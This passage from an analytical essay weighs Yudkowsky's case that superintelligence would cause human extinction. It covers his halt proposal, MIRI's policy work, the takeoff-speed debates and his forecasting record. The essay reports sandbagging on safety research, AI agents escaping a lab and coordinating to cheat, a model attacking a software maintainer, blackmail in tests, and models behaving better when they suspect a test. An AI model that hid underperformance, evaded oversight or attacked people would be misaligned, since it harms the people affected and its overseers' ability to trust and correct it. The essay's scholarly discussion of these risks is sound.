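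Each step rules out a way to avoid the problem raised in the one before, so the case is stronger than any single analogy in it. The list also depends heavily on a large gap between the last system that people can safely test and the first that could kill everyone. If AI develops gradually enough that dangerous goals cause limited disasters first, people will get some of the chances to try again that Yudkowsky thought they wouldn't have.

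### The *TIME* article

In the 2022 list, Yudkowsky rejected the option of simply not building AGI. He argued that restraint by the leading developers would only delay AGI without a worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software, which he proposed ten months later.

An open letter asked AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yudkowsky did not sign. In response, he wrote an article for *TIME*, published on 29 March 2023, that called the pause better than nothing but far too short. He argued that researchers had needed more than sixty years to get from the first idea of AI to its present abilities, and that making superhuman AI safe could well take at least half that long. He was somewhat encouraged by friends'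 reports that people outside the industry, on first hearing about the risk of extinction, tended to say that perhaps nobody should build AGI.

He asked for the following:

- An indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries.
- The closure of all the large computer clusters on which companies train the most powerful AI.
- A ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, which governments would lower as algorithms became more efficient.
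- Immediate agreements between countries to keep the banned work from moving abroad, and tracking of every GPU sold.
- Willingness to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement was building one.
- A diplomatic position that preventing extinction by AI matters more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear states would accept some risk of such an exchange to stop large training runs.

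He would have liked one exception, for AI that worked only on biology and did not learn from internet text, but said he would drop it if it complicated matters.

*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* came up at a White House press briefing within days. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where users discussed a copy of the article, one commenter cited the threat of strikes on nuclear powers as a reason to reject the idea that large enough stakes justify extreme acts. Other critics said that Yudkowsky was calling for violence.

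Yudkowsky replied on 30 March that every law rests on force, since people who defy it go to jail and may be shot if they try to escape. He said he had been open about the harm his proposal could cause so that people could argue it was too great. He distinguished lawful from unlawful force. For example, he thinks restrictive housing rules are wrong, but that they would not justify shooting a city councillor. The next day he denied that he had suggested using nuclear weapons. He meant that states should be ready to bomb a dangerous data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He said they should announce this well in advance, because unclear threats had helped to start both world wars.

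This answers the charge that he encouraged private attacks, and it fits his warning of the year before. It defends the strikes less completely. Treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them, so an attack on a country that never signed is hard to describe as law enforcement. Yudkowsky conceded that this would be extraordinary, and cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. Iraq, however, had no nuclear weapons to respond with. The case for risking nuclear war also depends on how likely extinction is. The risk is easy to defend at the 99.5% that Yudkowsky once gave a New York Times reporter, but much harder at 5%.

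He did not expect anyone to adopt the plan. He wrote that he had spent twenty years trying to create other options and now expected everyone to die, but that a coalition of nuclear powers could still choose to prevent this.

### MIRI adopts the halt

MIRI adopted this position in 2024. In its April newsletter, MIRI (2024) named broad public communication and policy change as its new top priority. It had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments could agree to hold back the most advanced AI for a very long time. In the communications strategy that followed, MIRI aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and said it believed that "nothing less than this" would be enough. It was wary of the usual compromises over legislation because a partial halt might not prevent the disaster at all.

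The change suited Yudkowsky's views better than it suited the staff he had helped recruit. One reader of MIRI's strategy update pointed out that people chosen for their technical skill and optimism about alignment would now have to do outreach and policy. MIRI partly addressed this problem by setting up a technical governance team, which studied how a halt could work.

Two of its members, Barnett and Scher (2025), compared several possible futures in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, including one in which governments regulate AI as lightly as they do today and another in which countries slow one another down through threats of sabotage. Barnett and Scher judged that every path carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe except "Off Switch and Halt", in which countries build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI work and then use them. MIRI (2025) later considered a more cautious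 alternative, a single international project under tight controls with all other development banned, and concluded that by far the most likely result was still that everyone dies. On this view, competition makes things worse, but ending it would not save anyone, because researchers in the one remaining project would still not know how to align what they built.

In November 2025 the team published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues). It proposed a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would limit the computation used to train an AI, and would check compliance by tracking AI chips and inspecting how their owners use them. They would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using today's AI where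 it is safe. The halt would last until development could proceed without the risk of extinction, war or catastrophic misuse.

The draft supplied much of the detail missing from the *TIME* article. It described its plan as technically workable if countries adopted it at once, but acknowledged that the political will did not exist. Better algorithms could also weaken the plan's limit on computation, because they achieve more with each unit of computation.

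### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers, on 16 September 2025. Its thesis, which Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* quotes, is that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques". An AI built on a much deeper understanding might be safe.

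Most of the reasoning comes from the 2022 list, but the book makes it far easier to follow. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that engineers grow a modern AI more than they design it, since nobody chooses or understands the individual numbers in the network. They open chapters with parables and compare alignment to fields in which small errors have been fatal or beyond repair, such as space probes and nuclear reactors. The middle of the book is a story about an AI called Sable, which escapes from the company that made it, gathers money and human helpers, and wipes out humanity. They present the story as one of many possible routes to that ending and are much more confident about the ending than about any particular route, as a novice can be sure of losing to a chess champion without foreseeing the moves.

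Their policy demands are close to those of 2023. They want governments to move all the most powerful AI chips into places that international monitors can watch, and to ban research into more efficient training. For anyone outside the monitored system, they suggest a limit as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. They still support threatening force, as a last resort, against a country that defies the ban. The book's tone is more hopeful than that of "Death with Dignity". Yudkowsky and Soares point out that humanity has so far avoided a nuclear war that many people in the 1950s thought inevitable, because leaders on both sides understood that they would lose it too.

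The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* list for combined print and electronic nonfiction, and number eight on the hardcover list. Within days of publication, the authors appeared on CNN, ABC and the podcast of Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. Bannon called the book a must-read for the whole nation. Its other admirers included the actor Whoopi Goldberg and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI. In January 2026 Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress.

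Reviewers were more divided. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) countered the book's examples of ignored dangers, such as leaded petrol and Chernobyl, with famous predictions of disaster that failed, and noted that Yudkowsky had once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010". But the reviewer added that an overconfident person with a record of false alarms can still be right. Yudkowsky's record is a reason to doubt his dates and his certainty, but it is little evidence about whether training can give an AI the intended goals.

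### The halt and Amodei's slowdown in 2026

By mid-2026 MIRI was campaigning in several ways. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) lists an op-ed in *The Hill*, a newspaper read in Congress, that urged the US government to lead in coordinating a global halt. It also describes a public debate with Soares on the panel, which ended with the host, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, declaring his support for a treaty banning superintelligence.

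On the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien (2026) reviewed the past year in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. They described AI agents that got loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. According to the post, groups of these agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire computing resources. They complained that OpenAI disclosed the events late and incompletely. Such incidents are closer to the book's story than anything its readers had seen in 2025, although people did regain control.

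Between that post and early November, MIRI published a statement by Aaron Scher of the governance team, which Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on MIRI's behalf. Scher begins by observing that MIRI has warned of extinction for over two decades and that the policy world has learned of the danger only recently. Yudkowsky thus still supported MIRI's public position, though others now wrote much of it.

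Some of MIRI's autumn papers respond to common objections. MIRI and its analysts answer the suggestion that someone could always unplug a rogue AI by saying that agents will probably soon be able to keep themselves running without human help. A memo last updated in October collects Chinese statements since 2017 in favour of international cooperation on AI. These statements are evidence that China would join talks, though it could still refuse inspectors.

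In November MIRI took the message to the general public with a video advertisement that it planned to show in cinemas. In *rcc's Shortform*, the LessWrong user rcc (2026) objected that the video never defines superintelligence or explains why it would kill anyone. The criticism is fair, because the campaign's case depends heavily on the steps of an argument.

By then the heads of AI companies were also talking about going slower. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of AI so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, independent evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government control over the pace of the most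 advanced work. The speed limit could be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor.

Amodei opposes a halt, which he thinks is infeasible. He also thinks it would be undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would miss out on cures and economic growth. Above all, he believes careful developers can make the risk very small, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

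Amodei and Yudkowsky agree that the outcome depends on how people build AI and that AI improving itself is especially dangerous, but they disagree about what care can achieve with present methods. Amodei thinks each delay lets evaluators find and fix problems before the next model, while Yudkowsky thinks the problems that matter appear only in a system too strong to correct, so a 90-day wait cannot replace thirty years of research. Amodei's promise to stop has the same weakness, since it relies on a warning arriving in time. The halt's weakness is that rival powers would have to accept inspections and trust the results for decades, whereas Amodei's law could begin without their agreement.

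The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will go well if everyone does their job. Soares went further and signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and accuses the company of racing to build the systems it warns about. The other signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker and Guillaume Verdon, an entrepreneur who campaigns for faster technological progress, so signing the statement does not imply support for a halt.

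## Where his critics disagree and what the evidence shows

Yudkowsky and his critics have argued since 2008 about how gradually AI improves, which partly determines whether Amodei's 90-day wait would help. They also disagree about how hard alignment is and how much weight his forecasts deserve.

### How fast AI will improve

Yudkowsky (2008) made the case for a very fast takeoff in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", one of his two chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. An AI that could rewrite itself, an ability he had stressed in 2002, might find further improvements each time it became a better program. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built layer by layer in Chicago in 1942. While the pile was small, each splitting atom caused fewer than one further split on average, and the reaction died out. Once the average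 reached 1.0006, the reaction grew by itself.

The same arithmetic applies to an AI's improvements. If each improvement leads to 0.9994 further improvements on average, the chain ends after about 1,700 of them, which is 1/(1 − 0.9994). If the average is 1.0006, the chain can grow until something outside the process limits it. A small gain in ability could therefore turn an AI that stalls into one that takes off, and its makers might get little warning.

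He also thought that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein, which looks enormous to us, is tiny on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, so an AI might cross it very quickly. Yudkowsky admitted that he assumed large jumps partly because that was the cautious choice for safety work. The reactor comparison explains how a sudden takeoff could happen, but it gives no figure for AI, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

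Robin Hanson challenged this view on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in late 2008, and MIRI published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* in 2013. Yudkowsky expected an AI to pull far ahead of everything else within "weeks or hours rather than years or decades" (quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*). According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something closer to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, with many people improving many technologies over decades.

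Hanson's best example was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In the 1960s Engelbart's team set out to build computer tools that would help them build better ones. They understood the future of computing better than almost anyone, yet they lost most of their funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are not enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones from a large community of builders and users. He also doubted that one project could get far ahead, because information leaks between competitors. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop of using tools to build better tools was too weak, since the tools never improved the brains of the people using them.

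Modern AI developed in a way neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had described. Hanson expected computer copies of human brains to come first. Yudkowsky had put little faith in neural networks, and later said he was surprised by how simple a design could produce general abilities once companies supplied enough computing power. He took this as evidence that the truth was even further from Hanson's position than his own had been. He also conceded that it made it more plausible that AI would stay for a long time at interesting levels below superintelligence. *More Was Possible*, Collier's review of his 2025 book, points out that AI has already spent plenty of time between the village idiot and Einstein.

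Paul Christiano offered a third view in written discussions with Yudkowsky in 2021. He expected AI to transform the world within years, but without a sudden jump. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that can do something extraordinary, somebody will build one that does it slightly worse, and that this earlier AI will already be worth a great deal of money. He expected investors to fund the obvious improvements, leaving few large ones for a single project to find. Yudkowsky replied that humans had outstripped chimpanzees without a smooth build-up. Christiano thought this was a poor guide to AI, because evolution did not select for skill with technology, whereas companies are trying to produce useful AI.

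As a test of his view, Paul Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky expected regulation and slow adoption to keep AI's effect on the economy small until very late.

By 2026 researchers could begin to measure the feedback loop. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current speed-up, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The doubling is uncertain, since the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other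 companies' models. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That precaution fits Hanson's point about leaks, since it assumes that rivals could use what Anthropic had learned.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her estimate has three steps:

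1. A model's ability depends on both its training computation and the efficiency of its software. If computation grows at the old rate, software must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Better software takes research labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so the company needs four to nine times as much labour.
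3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore put the present figure at about ten, close to the twelve that Anthropic staff informally reported.

She wrote that if the speed-up keeps reinforcing itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks she and METR give AI too much of the credit. A company whose researchers work faster has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. In the model he used, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computation^0.45, so doubling labour alone makes progress about 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both makes it twice as fast. If Anthropic did expand its research computation in proportion to labour, AI's share of the speed-up falls below half. A feedback loop that needs more and more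 chips is also less likely to finish within weeks.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in a heading of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). According to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet" (October 2026), about 88% of code changes there still needed a human to steer or contribute. Yet The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that in November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. He may have meant something weaker, since the article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design and debug its successors, but the two statements are still hard to reconcile fully.

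So far the evidence fits Christiano's picture best. AI is helping to build better AI, as Yudkowsky predicted, but the process takes months and large human staffs, and it is happening at several companies. Christiano himself now expects events to move very quickly. In *Paul Christiano* (November 2026), he told Dwarkesh Patel that without a slowdown there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He runs the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, but he was speaking for himself.

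These estimates support Yudkowsky less than they seem to. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. Christiano still does not think disaster is nearly certain. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano puts the risk at 50% if development proceeds as fast as possible. Christiano doubts that any single current method has better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence, but he hopes that AIs will find a solution during the intelligence explosion. He wants developers to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and secrets from theft, a more limited demand than MIRI's halt.

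But his one-in-three scenario would probably fail his own economic test. World output is nowhere near doubling in four years, so a superintelligence that arrived in 2027 and soon transformed the economy would do so without that doubling happening first. Repeating METR's measurement in 2027 would help settle the dispute, if METR could also see how much research computation Anthropic had added. It would favour Yudkowsky if the pace doubled again in a few months with little extra computation. It would favour Christiano or Hanson if the pace levelled off or rivals kept up with one another.

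### How hard alignment is

A gradual takeoff makes alignment easier only if people can learn from the weaker systems. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, challenged Yudkowsky on this in dialogues that MIRI published in late 2021. Ngo thought AI might become very good at science, including alignment research, before it had the large-scale goals that would make it dangerous. Such an AI could be better at understanding the world than at acting in it, and people could use its answers to make the next system safe.

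Yudkowsky thought the danger came from the plans an AI would need to solve a very hard problem. The AI must search a huge number of possible plans for one that works despite obstacles. People who might interfere are among those obstacles, so a search good enough to find the solution will also tend to find ways around them. Ngo asked what successful predictions this theory of goal-directed minds had made in advance. Yudkowsky compared his confidence to that of a physicist who rejects a perpetual motion machine without inspecting its gears. The comparison would be convincing if the theory had an experimental record like that of thermodynamics, but Ngo was asking whether it had one.

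Reviewers of the 2025 book noticed the same gap. The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, accepts that a superintelligence with its own long-term goals could kill everyone, but objects that Yudkowsky and Soares offer little argument that nobody can build one without such goals.

Christiano replied to "AGI Ruin" in June 2022 with "Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer". He agreed that AI could well take power from humanity permanently and that the world was preparing badly. But he objected that Yudkowsky moved too easily between the claim that people must succeed on the first attempt with an AI that could kill them and the claim that they can learn little from earlier failures. Christiano rejected the second claim, arguing that researchers can build weak systems that deceive people or exploit errors in their scoring, and study how to prevent this. He also expected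 AI to contribute a great deal to alignment research before it could overpower humanity, partly because checking research is often easier than producing it.

Christiano thought animal breeding was a better comparison for AI training than natural selection, since breeders choose what they want and watch the results. He thought that careful people breeding humans for friendliness over many generations would probably have succeeded, and that the method might fail only at levels far above present human ability. Yudkowsky can accept all of that and still object that a superintelligence would be far above human ability, where the method might fail.

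In November 2025, the founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, attacked the book more broadly in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They argued that evolution controls the brain only indirectly, through a genome that contains none of what an animal learns in its life, whereas training adjusts every number in a network directly. They compared training to raising a child in a culture that condemns lending at interest, since the child will very probably grow up to condemn it too.

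Barnett and colleagues also wrote that the book offered almost no evidence that present methods give AI alien motives. Yudkowsky and Soares had listed cases such as a model that blackmailed people in tests, chatbots that flattered users, and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answered that these behaviours were rare and all too human-like. They thought no result could count against the theory, because its defenders could explain good behaviour as well as bad. They argued that AI would pass through many levels of power between helplessness and the ability to take over, and that developers could correct problems along the way, as OpenAI had done from GPT-1 to GPT-5.

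The LessWrong user S.K. replied that some AI behaviour does look strange by human standards, such as one chatbot's obsession with spirals. S.K. also argued that human motives in an AI would offer little reassurance, given what some humans have done with power. No AI of the time could have survived without people, S.K. added, so the absence of takeover attempts showed little about what a stronger one would do. Another reader, on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that it is unreasonable to demand examples first because some dangers may appear only in very capable systems.

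That last reply is sound, but it does not justify near-certainty. Collier makes a related complaint, that the book reaches Yudkowsky's earlier conclusion from a different premise. In 2006, she writes, he expected programmers to build AI by hand and predicted that its values would change suddenly as it improved itself. The book instead treats the fact that engineers grow AI as a reason to expect alien values. She thinks the case depends on a fast takeoff, which the book hardly defends. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments do not depend on one. He can argue without it that a superintelligence might have the wrong goals, but he then needs some other reason why people would fail to notice and correct those goals in time.

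"Covert underperformance on safety research tasks" (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the company's GPT-6 Astra model did worse on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research, and about 16% when OpenAI described it as improving AI's abilities. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference. Astra's gap grew during training. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance, and the company did not find its exact cause.

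Yudkowsky had warned about this kind of hidden failure, and it affects the work that Christiano hopes AI will do. But the model's apparent reasons are less alien than Yudkowsky's theory would suggest. The drop coincided with ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI said that an open refusal would arguably have been right in many cases. Staff also caught the problem while the model was still weak enough to study, as Yudkowsky's critics expected.

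"Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident" (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) describes a test in July in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. In the institute's replays of the scenario, the model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person. When asked separately, the same model often said that attacking would be harmful, so it evidently could recognise harm and still attack.

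Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Better training could explain the drop, but the models may also have behaved well because they suspected a test, in which case the lower rate doesn't show what they would do elsewhere. Researchers could separate the two explanations by building tests that models do not recognise, or by suppressing a model's internal representation of being tested and seeing whether attacks return. A low rate under those conditions would be evidence for the optimists. Yudkowsky could still reply that no test covers an AI strong enough to win. That gives Barnett and colleagues' charge some force, because he has not clearly said what result from a weaker system would change his mind.

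### His record as a forecaster

Few readers can check every step of these arguments, so many rely partly on Yudkowsky's judgment. In "On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates" (2022), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued that they relied on it too much. His first example was from 1999, when Yudkowsky gave humanity no more than a 30% chance of survival and thought a war with nanotechnology weapons was likely before 2015. In 2001, Yudkowsky's institute expected its own small team to reach the final stage of building a superhuman AI around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel also thought that in the 2008 debate Yudkowsky had been far too sure that a small project would make a sudden jump in AI.

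Garfinkel's list consists mostly of failures, so it cannot show how often Yudkowsky is right. It also does not settle how much the views he wrote down at twenty should count against him at forty, especially as he has publicly rejected many of them. His largest success is important but hard to score. He treated superhuman AI as a serious danger when very few researchers did, and many researchers now share at least part of his concern.

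In his old errors, as in his present position, he reasoned from a theory to a disaster or a breakthrough, and in the old cases he was more confident than events justified. His other chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, on errors in judging large risks, describes an experiment in which people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer. The answer fell outside those ranges more than 40% of the time, which is a reason to be careful with his own estimate of a 99.5% chance of extinction.

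He did better at predicting whether an AI would reach the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by 2025. He and Christiano chose this question because their views of AI progress led to different odds, at least 16% for Yudkowsky and less than 8% for Christiano. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold threshold.

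Both men had thought the result unlikely, but Yudkowsky had given it at least twice the probability Christiano had. On this evidence alone, someone who trusted them equally beforehand should now favour Yudkowsky's view by two to one. If no AI had won gold, that person should have favoured Christiano's only slightly, by about 92 to 84. The result supports Yudkowsky's view on the speed of progress but has little bearing on whether AI will have the wrong goals.

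Dozens of forecasts with clear odds and dates would be a much better test, but Yudkowsky has made few. He is more confident about the outcome than about how or when it will come about. That would make his early mistakes about dates less damaging, but it also leaves fewer ways to check his central prediction before it matters.
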